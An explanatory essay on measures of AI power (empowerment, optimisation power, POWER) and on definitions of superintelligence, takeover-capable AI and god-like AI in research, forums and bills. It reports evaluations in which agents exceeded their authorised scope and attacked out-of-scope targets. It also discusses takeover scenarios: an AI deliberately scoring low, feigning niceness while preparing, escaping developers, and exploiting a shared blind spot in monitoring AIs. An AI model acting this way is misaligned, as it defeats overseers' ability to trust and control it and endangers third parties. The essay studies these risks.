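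Knowledge can also raise empowerment. If the labels have worn off the two lamp buttons and either wiring is equally likely, an agent can't predict what pressing a button will do. Its empowerment is zero given what it knows, but 1 bit if someone tells it which button is which. Salge and colleagues note that, on average, an agent that can tell which situation it is in has at least as much empowerment as one that can't.

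Most early work assumed that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. This can't lower empowerment, because the agent can always ignore the new information. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that such feedback would make little difference in most situations. It would surely matter in pinball, where a player who pressed the flippers on a fixed schedule would soon lose the ball.

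### Optimisation power

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring what it achieves. His measure requires a ranking of outcomes from the agent's point of view and a way of counting them. You count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent got, and work out what fraction of all outcomes they make up. Its optimisation power is

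log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits, and one in the best trillionth about 40. An agent on the open grid that reaches its first-choice cell in two moves has hit one outcome in 13, which scores 3.70 bits. If it reaches only its third choice, it scores log₂(13/3), or 2.12 bits. In the corridor, it can score at most 2.32 bits.

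Those figures count all 13 cells equally. Yudkowsky describes the score as a measure of how improbable the result would be without any optimisation, so one could instead weight each cell by how likely an agent moving at random would be to end there. Only one of the 25 sequences ends two cells to the north, so an agent that wants to be there and succeeds scores 4.64 bits. Five sequences end where the agent began, so an agent that wants to end there and succeeds scores only 2.32 bits, even though it also gets exactly what it wants.

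An observer also needs a reason for choosing a particular ranking. Thirty coin flips will produce some sequence of heads and tails, and an observer who decided afterwards that a hidden mind had wanted that exact sequence could credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky argues that assuming a mind with particular wishes is justified only if it predicts events better than a simpler explanation would. For example, we can explain a coin that always lands heads without assuming that a mind wants heads.

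Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* found cases where the score doesn't match how hard a task is. One compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a very short program could do it. In the second, the digits must form a music file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task is much harder for a programmer. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random, and that what impresses people depends on which shortcuts they find obvious.

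### Average success across many goals

A third measure doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) and named it POWER, in capitals, to distinguish it from the ordinary word. It measures how well an agent in a given position would do if it acted as well as possible, averaged over a range of possible goals. The full formula also leaves out the reward for the agent's present state and adjusts for how much the agent cares about the future. Turner and colleagues used POWER to prove that, in many environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep more options open.

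For a simplified version on the grid, suppose every cell has a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent earns the score of the cell where it stands after two moves. If it can choose among n cells and picks the best, it earns n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.5 when there is only one cell to choose from.

| Measure | What it counts | Open grid | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Results the agent can choose between | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits |
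| Optimisation power | How small a target the agent hit, counting cells equally | At most 3.70 bits | At most 2.32 bits |
| POWER, simplified | Average success if the agent plays perfectly, across many goals | 0.93 | 0.83 |

All three measures are higher for the open grid, but by different amounts. If an agent could reach a thousand times as many cells, its empowerment would rise by about 10 bits, while its simplified POWER would rise only from 0.93 to just under 1. A different range of goals would give different figures.

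### A dictator, a virus, a missile program and a sealed machine

These measures work neatly on grids, but they give some odd results for the kinds of power people worry about.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) normally measures an agent's empowerment by how much its actions can change what it observes. A dictator who can give any one of a thousand orders, each with a different result, has about 10 bits of empowerment if he can see the results. If his officials report a victory whatever happens, his empowerment falls to zero, even if his army is burning villages, because the reports no longer depend on his orders. The paper also allows for measuring the state of the environment itself, which would still give him about 10 bits. That version is better for judging how dangerous he is, because his orders can do the same harm whether or not he sees the results.

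A virus can kill millions of people and close schools around the world, so it would be very powerful by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Its empowerment is roughly zero, because it doesn't choose between results. Its optimisation power can be high if we count the natural selection that shaped it. A coronavirus has about 30,000 letters of genetic code, each with four possibilities, so hitting one exact sequence by chance would be worth 60,000 bits. The true figure is lower because many other sequences would spread just as well, but it could easily exceed the dictator's score. A high score makes some sense, because natural selection did find something very improbable, even though it can't change course quickly.

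The most worrying case is the hypothetical missile program, a few lines of code that can either launch every missile a country has or do nothing. It has two results to choose between, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit and its simplified POWER is two-thirds, the same as for the agent with the lamp. Optimisation power doesn't clearly apply, because the program has no wishes. If someone assigns it a preference for war, its score depends on how likely a war was without it. All these measures count how many results an agent can choose between or how improbable they are, but not how much they matter.

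One way to fix this is to measure how the system changes everyone else's control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* calculates a person's empowerment in a place shared with a robot, given how the robot behaves. For the missile program, this approach would give a much more sensible answer than 1 bit, because a launch would destroy most of the options of millions of people. It would also count the harm done by the virus. But an earthquake destroys people's options too, so a definition of god-like AI based on other people's losses must also require that the machine can choose what happens.

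A highly intelligent system with no outputs has no actions to choose from. Its empowerment and optimisation power are both zero, and its simplified POWER is 0.5, the same as a stone's. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that a vastly intelligent AI with sensors and electricity but no way to act would therefore count as having no intelligence. The objection holds if these measures are used to define intelligence, but they are correct as measures of control, since the system can't affect anything. However, a score of zero applies to the system with its current connections, and doesn't show how it would behave if someone gave it different ones.

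### Which outcomes count, and how soon

A more general objection is that the scores depend on how someone divides up the world. If the agent on the grid could choose which quarter of a cell to stand in, and tell the quarters apart, it could reach 52 places in the open and 20 in the corridor. Both scores would rise by 2 bits. The gap would stay at 1.38 bits, so the comparison still holds, but only because every cell was divided in the same way.

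Outcomes in the real world are divided much less evenly. A program that can write 1,000 characters in a private file and read them back, choosing each from 64 symbols, has an empowerment of 6,000 bits, because each character is worth 6 bits. A program that can only choose whether or not to start a nuclear war has an empowerment of 1 bit, so by this measure the first program has 6,000 times as much control.

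The best reply is to choose the outcomes first. If the only outcomes counted are which cities are still standing, the diary gives no control and the missile program has all of it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* similarly treats empowerment as a property of an agent and its environment together, for a stated time and level of detail. Choosing the outcomes first makes the measure usable, but somebody has to decide which outcomes matter. Definitions based on human performance have the same difficulty with "domains of interest".

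The time allowed matters just as much. Salge and colleagues observe that, over a single move, an agent locked in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. If the room is three cells by three and the agent starts in the middle, both agents can reach five cells in one move. In two moves, the agent in the room can reach nine cells and the agent in the field 13. In ten moves, the totals are nine and 221. A test that lasts an afternoon could likewise miss the control that an AI would gain by spending a year winning contracts and making itself hard to replace.

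No single length of time is correct. A dictator has much more control over the next month than over the next century, when he will be dead and his successors may undo everything he did. One could state the score for several periods, such as a day, a year and ten years.

### Skill and position

Another objection is that these measures confuse an agent's intelligence with its resources. Soon after Yudkowsky published his post, a reader pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous, abandoned bank account. He can now bring about things that Einstein couldn't, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein. Yudkowsky replied to the first reader that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits in one field. His definition requires an agent to do well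 in many fields without wasting resources.

One could try to remove the advantage of wealth by dividing the bits by the resources spent. In the forum thread *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied that the measure already accounts for the use of resources such as computing time and memory, presumably because an AI that spends all its time calculating ends up with a worse outcome by its own ranking. That would penalize waste, but it wouldn't correct for differences in starting resources. The man with the password started with more than Einstein and may not have wasted any of it.

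Empowerment and POWER have nearly the opposite fault, because they barely measure skill. Both are defined for an agent that chooses its actions as well as possible. A grandmaster and a beginner who start from the same chess position against the same opponent have the same moves available, including the ones that would win. Being better at working out what to do can't raise an agent's empowerment, although knowing a password can. A weak AI agent and a strong one with the same internet connection could therefore have the same empowerment, because each could in principle send whatever commands would do the most damage.

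An engineer can still use that figure as a worst case. If even the best possible sequence of commands couldn't open a floodgate, the engineer can rule out that danger without knowing how clever the system is. This is the reasoning behind "least privilege", and it partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for limiting power. To measure skill, an examiner would have to give different agents the same starting position, resources and goal, and compare how well they do. If some of those agents are people, this becomes another comparison with human performance, though one scored by changes in the world rather than by exam marks.

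### Measuring the real world

Nobody can calculate any of the three measures for the world as a whole. An agent with five possible actions has 25 sequences of two moves, nearly 10 million sequences of ten moves, and about 10⁷⁰ sequences of a hundred, and each sequence may have many possible results. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls empowerment "notoriously expensive to compute" and describes the true value as an ideal that researchers usually approximate. One approximation keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from where those end. Others use neural networks. In 2013, Salge and colleagues reported very little experience with real robots, apart from a simple demonstration on Sony's robot dog AIBO.

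Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems. He defends it as a "gold standard", a simple statement of what practical methods are trying to approximate. The Legg-Hutter score can be defended in a similar way, but it can't be calculated exactly either. Ideal measures like these can help show that an argument is wrong, as the sealed machine example does for the claim that high intelligence always means high power. But a regulator can't use them as a limit for refusing licences, because nobody can work out whether a system has exceeded it.

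Small, well-defined settings are more promising. A bank could list the payments an AI agent can make, check which ones a person could stop, and test how many the agent can complete. The result would not apply to the rest of the world, but the bank might use it to decide which permissions to remove.

### A threshold for "god-like"

An example from Salge and colleagues suggests a threshold for god-like AI, which is that an agent is god-like if it can bring about any state of its world from any other. In a maze with 100 cells, an agent that has enough moves can reach every cell from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. This is a technical problem for Salge and colleagues, who want robots to use empowerment to decide where to go, because an agent that can do and see everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. They call the problem the "Tragedy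 of the Greek Gods", by analogy with the gods at Troy, who had to act through human fighters to have any meaningful involvement.

Whether a system counts as god-like then depends on the size of that world. A thermostat that can set a room to any of 16 temperatures, and can detect only those 16, has 4 bits of empowerment out of a possible 4, so it would count as god-like in a world consisting only of that room's temperature. In the whole physical world, the laws of physics keep any machine from reaching the maximum. A useful threshold needs a list of outcomes between these extremes, large enough to matter and short enough for some machine to control.

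For example, the list might cover who governs each of the world's roughly 200 countries ten years from now, with two rivals for power in each. An AI that could choose every winner without fail would have 200 bits of control over the list, and one that could do this in only half the countries would have 100. An AI whose choice won 95 percent of the time in every country would have about 143 bits, because unreliable control counts for less, as it did with the lamp. "God-like" could mean having at least 140 bits of control. These numbers are arbitrary, but people could argue about whether a system meets them, which they can't do with "transform the world".

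The definition should also include how much control people would keep over the outcomes on the same list. If the AI decides who wins every election and war, voters and generals have no control over those results. They might still have thousands of bits of control over other things, such as what they cook or write in their diaries. Similarly, a tortoise in a zoo pen may have as many options over two moves as a wild one. Adding up all the bits of control people have left would therefore hide their loss of control over the outcomes that matter.

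Opposition is the hardest part to specify. Calculations of empowerment usually treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed, but people who noticed a machine choosing their governments would try to stop it. Anyone setting the threshold therefore has to assume that people will resist, and state what defences they have, as those defining takeover-capable AI also try to do. A machine could then become god-like without improving, if people let enough of their defences decay.

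## Definitions by scope of action

Some definitions are based on scope of action, the range of things a system can do in the world. Such a definition can name one feat, such as taking over the world or surviving without human help, and apply to any system that could do it, instead of adding up everything a system can affect. People need to judge whether an AI could take over the world before a takeover happens. The definition therefore also has to state what the system would start with and who would oppose it, and someone has to work out what would count as evidence in advance.

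### Bostrom's superpowers

In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers", skills that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, another post for the reading group on the book, lists what the AI would use each one for. The last column adds examples, not from Bostrom, of tests that people could run beforehand.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | Possible evidence beforehand |
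|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | It measurably speeds up a laboratory's AI research |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | It beats skilled teams in long war games |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support | It changes the minds of volunteers in an experiment |
| Hacking | Stealing computers and money, and escaping control | It breaks into networks built for testing |
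| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Engineers build its designs and find that they work |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the takeover | It runs a small business at a profit |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacks better than any person or company, but not as well as everyone else put together, doesn't qualify. "Everyone else" presumably includes other AIs, so a system could lose a superpower when a rival laboratory's AI caught up. All the tests in the table fall far short of this standard, because an AI can pass one by outdoing only a few people.

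A low score isn't very reassuring either. An AI that is excellent at AI research might use that ability to build the social skills it lacks. It might also have a reason to score low on purpose. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI helps researchers improve it and gradually takes over most of that work. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only when it is ready.

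Bostrom also asks what skills a patient, well-coordinated agent would need to take over much of the reachable universe if it had no opponents. He thinks human intelligence is already enough. By that standard, humanity is already nearly god-like, and is held back only by its conflicts, impatience and accidents. Most of the difficulty in the other feats he describes therefore comes from the opponents.

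The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Someone in the reading group suggested that human power comes mainly from our ability to store and share knowledge, which may not be the same as general intelligence. If either is right, an intelligence score is a poor guide to what an AI could do, and it makes more sense to ask directly whether the AI could perform a particular feat.

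### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known feat in Bostrom's account of superintelligence is world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his term "decisive strategic advantage" as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Whoever has this advantage could use it to form a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

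The definition counts every resource the holder has, including weapons, money and allies, so a government of ordinary people could meet it. Whether a holder meets it also depends on how powerful its opponents are. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

The reading group tested the term against history. One member offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas, in which a few hundred men twice defeated an empire of millions. Others objected that disease and many local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Another member replied that an AI would find human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions. That seems plausible, but it means the Spaniards' advantage depended on divisions among the people they conquered as well as on steel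 weapons.

They also disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs. A sceptic pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. People still can't agree on who could have conquered whom in the 1940s, even though historians have far better records of that period than anyone will have of a future AI's abilities.

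The most useful evidence beforehand would be how far ahead the leading project is and how fast all the projects are improving. According to Grace, the leading project in Bostrom's historical examples was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. With a six-month lead, the leader would be about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if both doubled their capability every two years, and 64 times as capable if both doubled it every month.

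Paul Christiano, a researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's post, thought such an advantage unlikely. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, compared with roughly $80 trillion for the world economy at the time. Another reader argued that a project could manage with much less if it stole what it needed or controlled the right armies. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he expected the world to prepare before human-level AI arrived.

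Grace adds that extreme capability doesn't guarantee strategic advantage. Copies of one AI might together do more valuable work than all of humanity, but if thousands of owners direct them towards different goals, no single agent has the advantage. Showing that a system would have a strategic advantage therefore requires evidence of its abilities, of who controls the copies, and of whether the copies would act together.

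### Takeover-capable AI

A takeover-capable AI is one that could seize lasting control from humanity despite the defences in place. The AI itself has to end up in control, so a system that helps a general conquer the world doesn't meet the definition unless it could then take control from the general. Such an AI may not need to be cleverer than people in every way, since conquerors have often been cleverer than the people around them in only a few. Someone on an online forum about AI risk recommended the term because it describes what people fear without implying that the AI must belong to a different category of intelligence.

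The definition is about what an AI could do, so an AI could meet it without ever wanting to take over. Whether it covers a peaceful loss of control is less clear. If AIs became legal citizens, stood for office and fairly won most of the world's elections over several decades, people would have lost control. This probably wouldn't count as a takeover, because "seize" suggests force or trickery. A definition meant to include such cases would need to do so explicitly.

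Tests can measure parts of the feat. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from a simulated company network with strong security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the network had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

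A takeover would require many more skills than breaking into one small network, and people would fight back. Better evidence would come from exercises in which the AI faces alert human defenders with their own AI tools and has to keep whatever it gains.

### AI that can gain independence

Another forum user suggested asking whether an AI could gain independence by sustaining and copying itself without further human help, which would require obtaining its own energy and hardware. How intelligent it would have to be depends greatly on the resources it starts with. With an internet connection, it might do intellectual work for money and order circuit boards by post. With only the technology of the 1800s, it might mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer. On the Moon, it would have to make solar panels and chips from materials in the ground. A computer that already ran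 a factory could manage with less intelligence than an AI in any of these situations.

The internet example depends on what counts as human help. An AI that orders circuit boards still relies on the people who make and deliver them, just as most people rely on farmers. It could support itself in the human economy but would stop working soon after people disappeared. An AI that could keep going without people would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories, which is far harder. A definition should specify which kind of independence it requires.

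Neither version requires superintelligence, since bacteria have sustained and copied themselves for billions of years. Gaining independence also differs from taking over. A pet cat that runs away and lives by catching mice has become independent without taking over the house. The forum user saw it as an advantage that the term doesn't imply anything about an AI's values, so it isn't contradictory to describe an ethical AI as gaining independence.

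Partial evidence is easier to collect for self-replication than for world domination. AISI built RepliBench, a set of tests meant to detect emerging replication abilities. Another simple test is whether an AI can earn enough to cover its running costs, which a developer could check by giving it a supervised account, without letting it copy itself. If one copy costs $10 an hour to run, it has to earn $87,600 a year to pay for itself, and twice that to support a second copy.

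### Overwhelming superintelligence

Raemon, who writes on the same forum, used "overwhelming superintelligence" to name the AI that frightened people most, partly because others had begun to use "superintelligence" for much weaker systems. Such an AI is overwhelmingly more capable than humanity as a whole, not just any one person, and can outthink all of humanity strategically. Raemon feared that it would take any small mismatch between its aims and ours to extremes, and thought everyone would probably die unless its makers got its aims almost exactly right.

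Raemon thinks people could build a more moderate superintelligence, smarter than any individual, without everyone dying. But Raemon still worries that many copies of such a system, even if carefully controlled, might keep being very useful while steering matters to gain more power.

The term "overwhelming superintelligence" doesn't specify what resources the system has. One person in the discussion speculated that such a system might take over the planet from a machine with only a random number generator and a precise timer, but nobody explained how. It is also hard to imagine evidence that a system meets the definition, because nobody can organise a contest between a machine and eight billion people. One participant suggested a fairer comparison, with only as much human intelligence as people can actually coordinate. An AI that kept beating increasingly large groups, each with good tools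 and plenty of time, would at least be getting closer to the definition.

A critic in the replies objected to the word "overwhelmingly". An AI needn't be far smarter than humanity to overwhelm it, because the outcome depends on both the AI and the quality of people's countermeasures.

Raemon answered that this was more of a merit than a fault. The goal is to avoid an unfriendly AI that overwhelms us, either by not building AI above a certain level of power or by making civilisation more robust. A term that depends on both the AI's power and civilisation's robustness helps people keep both options in mind. Raemon admitted that the term was fuzzy, but thought that what it describes was fuzzy too.

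The critic wasn't satisfied, because someone choosing between the two remedies needs to know which problem they face. An engineer told only that the sea will overwhelm a town can't tell how high to build the wall. The critic believed that controlling an AI is basically hopeless above some level of capability, and wanted a separate name for that level. Raemon then partly withdrew the answer and explained that the term was meant for something closer to that level. To resist such an AI, humanity would have to change on a similar scale, for example by augmenting human intelligence or having powerful AIs guard the whole planet.

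The critic is right that the two quantities need separate names. But Raemon's first answer is better for judging how much danger people are in, and even the revised definition includes what humanity would need in order to resist.

### One AI in three worlds

Suppose an AI is about as good as the best human teams at research, business and persuasion, and can run thousands of copies of itself. To take over, it has to escape from its developer, obtain money, obtain more computers, gain control of something people can't live without, and stop them from taking it back. With weak defences, nobody is watching, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of these five stages. With moderate defences, auditors and security teams reduce that chance to 50 percent. With strong defences, trustworthy AIs monitor everything and people can run essential services by hand, which reduces it to 10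 percent. These numbers are invented, and the stages are assumed to be independent.

| Defences | Chance at each stage | Success in one attempt | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 59% | Almost 100% |
| Moderate | 50% | 3.1% | 96% |
| Strong | 10% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If "could take over" means having at least an even chance, the same program running on the same computers is takeover-capable in the first world but not in the third. In the second world, whether it is takeover-capable depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If people notice the first attempt and shut the AI down, it probably fails. If they don't notice, or they patch one hole and switch it back on, it can keep trying until it succeeds.

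The strong defences are also less secure than they look. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all the monitoring AIs share a blind spot, and that the AI they monitor would then do as well as it does against weak defences. Its overall chance of success in one attempt would rise from 0.001 percent to about 3 percent, with almost all of that risk coming from the shared blind spot.

Real tests also show, on a much smaller scale, that what a system can do depends on the defences it faces. GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's simulated network, which had no human defenders. But the security company Irregular also tested the model, and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

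### Systems that could build something worse

The critic also distinguished AIs that nobody can control from AIs that could build an uncontrollable AI. The critic thought a fairly modest superintelligence could very likely build an uncontrollable successor within months or years if people gave it the resources or it stole them, but was much less sure it could do so with very limited resources. Raemon found both kinds worrying, but the second somewhat less so.

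An AI that is beyond control and an AI that could build one call for different precautions. With the first, people can only hope that its makers gave it good aims. Ordinary security still applies to the second, and the most important thing to guard may be the computers it would need to build the first.

In the world with moderate defences, for example, the AI has a 3.1 percent chance of taking over in a single attempt. If it secretly uses a large data centre for a year to build a successor with a 99 percent chance of success at each stage, the successor has a 95 percent chance of taking over. A test of what the first AI could do by itself this week would miss nearly all of that danger.

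A definition based on whether a system "could build" uncontrollable AI is useful only if it specifies how much time and computing power the system has. Without those limits, the definition would also cover human engineers, who could presumably build such AI eventually if it is possible, and nobody would classify them as a kind of superintelligence.

### What a system could do and what it may do

A system's possible scope is what it could do, and its authorised scope is what people permit it to do, so two AIs with the same abilities can have very different jobs. Bostrom's oracles, genies and sovereigns differ mainly in authorised scope. *Superintelligence 15* explains that an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts by itself to pursue goals that may be long-range. According to the post, an AI with an ordinary office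 job would also be a sovereign, although the word suggests a ruler of the world.

Bostrom thinks that oracles, genies and sovereigns hardly differ in what they could ultimately do, because each could more or less imitate the others. If you ask an oracle how to run a company and follow its advice every day, it is in effect running the company through you. A genie commanded to make the company prosper until further notice is close to a sovereign, and a sovereign can answer questions as an oracle does. A pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic, is also an oracle in Bostrom's sense.

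A bank might use one model to answer customers' questions, to pay invoices when a clerk tells it to, and to manage a budget unsupervised. The model's authorised scope, meaning what it is allowed to do, grows with each job. Its possible scope, meaning what it is able to do, depends on its skill and on the systems it is connected to. If the bank disconnects the model from the payment system, its possible scope shrinks. A written rule against making payments reduces only its authorised scope, so it prevents payments only if the model follows it.

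Wider permission is tempting because supervision takes time. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI that checks in with a person once a day would lose little, but one that had to explain every small decision might be too slow to compete. As companies let AIs do longer tasks without checking in, it matters more whether the AIs stay within the limits they were given.

### Breaches of authorised scope

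In 2026 evaluators began to measure how often AI agents go beyond what they are authorised to do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July cybersecurity test with 122 runs across several models. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

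AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet, so the internet was within their possible scope and they didn't break out of anything. OpenAI says AISI had authorised them to attack only the simulated networks, but hadn't told them explicitly how they could use the internet.

AISI later tested OpenAI's models entirely in simulation, with the filters that normally block dangerous activity switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran fewer tests on that model. Astra still attacked out-of-scope software occasionally after AISI rewrote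 the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI's main reservation was that a model may behave differently when it detects a simulation.

OpenAI's own test put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI built the test after a July incident in which its agents left an internal evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Given a very hard or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted limits in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If breach rates measured power, Astra would be much more powerful than Sol on one test and much less powerful on the other. The rates more likely reflect the tasks, the instructions and how each model responds to them.

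A breach rate doesn't measure how much damage a system could do. An AI that could take over the world but always obeyed its instructions would have a breach rate of zero. The 29.2 percent does reflect some skill, since a model that attempted an attack in every run and always failed would also have scored zero. That skill was enough to succeed against simulated software, but in July a maintainer of a real project refused to accept the code that one agent had submitted.

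AISI (2026) counts respecting the limits a model has been given as part of alignment, so a high rate of breaches is instead evidence of poor alignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking breaches seriously even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking so, and it frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because, as Eastern Eye reports, the model didn't reliably stay within its scope and authorisation.

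How much harm a breach can do depends on the system's possible scope. An AI that ignores its limits in 30 percent of runs is a nuisance if it can only rearrange files in a test folder. One that ignores them once in 10,000 runs could cause a disaster if it controls a power grid and runs every minute, because it would exceed its authority about once a week.

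## How laws, open letters and companies define superintelligence

A legislator who wants to ban superintelligence needs a more detailed definition than a philosopher does, because developers need to know in advance which systems they may not build. Since 2025, campaigners and politicians have written definitions for this purpose. Companies have used the word for their products and plans, and the US government has adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

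Suppose an AI does every kind of desk work better than any individual person. It acts only when asked, and even many copies working together can't match a large organisation. Whether this "desk system" would be a superintelligence depends on whose definition one uses.

### Campaigners

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support for building it and a "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and keep it under control. The sentence they signed doesn't define superintelligence. The closest thing to a definition is in an accompanying paragraph, which describes companies' plans to build a superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all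 cognitive tasks".

"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. The desk system beats each person but not a large organisation, so it qualifies only under the first reading, and only if its lead is large enough to count as significant. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", which leaves out the tasks and seems to require a larger margin.

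This vagueness does less harm in an open letter than it would in a law, since nobody can be prosecuted under a letter. It may have helped attract signatories as different as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. But they could easily disagree about whether the ban covers the desk system, which would mean they hadn't all asked for the same ban.

*The Compendium* (2024), an argument about extinction risk by Connor Leahy and four co-authors, describes a path from human-level AI through superintelligence to "godlike AI". Here "godlike" means something beyond superintelligence, much as Hogarth made superintelligence only one of his conditions for God-like AI. A regulator using this sequence would still have to decide where each stage begins.

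The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so far above ours that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The desk system probably couldn't do that. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, rather than rely on inspectors to apply the definition to each new model.

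### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. Under their definition, an artificial superintelligence has to meet three conditions:

1. It can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
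2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It may be able to modify or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

An AI also counts if someone could "easily" modify it to meet all three.

The second condition is much weaker than Good's or Bostrom's. Many writers would use "AGI" for an AI that only matches people across most domains. The definition also requires independence and self-modification, which Good and Bostrom did not.

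The third condition is hard to apply because it requires only a potential ability that could plausibly get around human control, and evaluators could almost never rule that out for a capable system. The condition also makes danger part of the definition, so if evaluators found that a system posed no unprecedented risk, it wouldn't count as a superintelligence, however clever it was.

These faults matter less than they would in a ban, because Hawley and Blumenthal use the definition only to guide evaluators. They want the Department of Energy to test advanced systems, tell Congress whether any could become superintelligent, and develop options, possibly including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. Developers would have to take part if their system took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and would pay at least $1 million a day if they refused.

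The evaluators would also look for "loss-of-control" incidents, which include any case where an AI goes beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. That would cover a breach like the ones AISI found in its tests, whether or not anyone called the system superintelligent.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a superintelligence as an AI that meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it can plan and carry out a scheme to take power away from humanity, for instance by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

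OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra was AGI in the modest sense of matching people across a broad range of tasks, a permanent ban on superintelligence would have covered a product OpenAI had just released.

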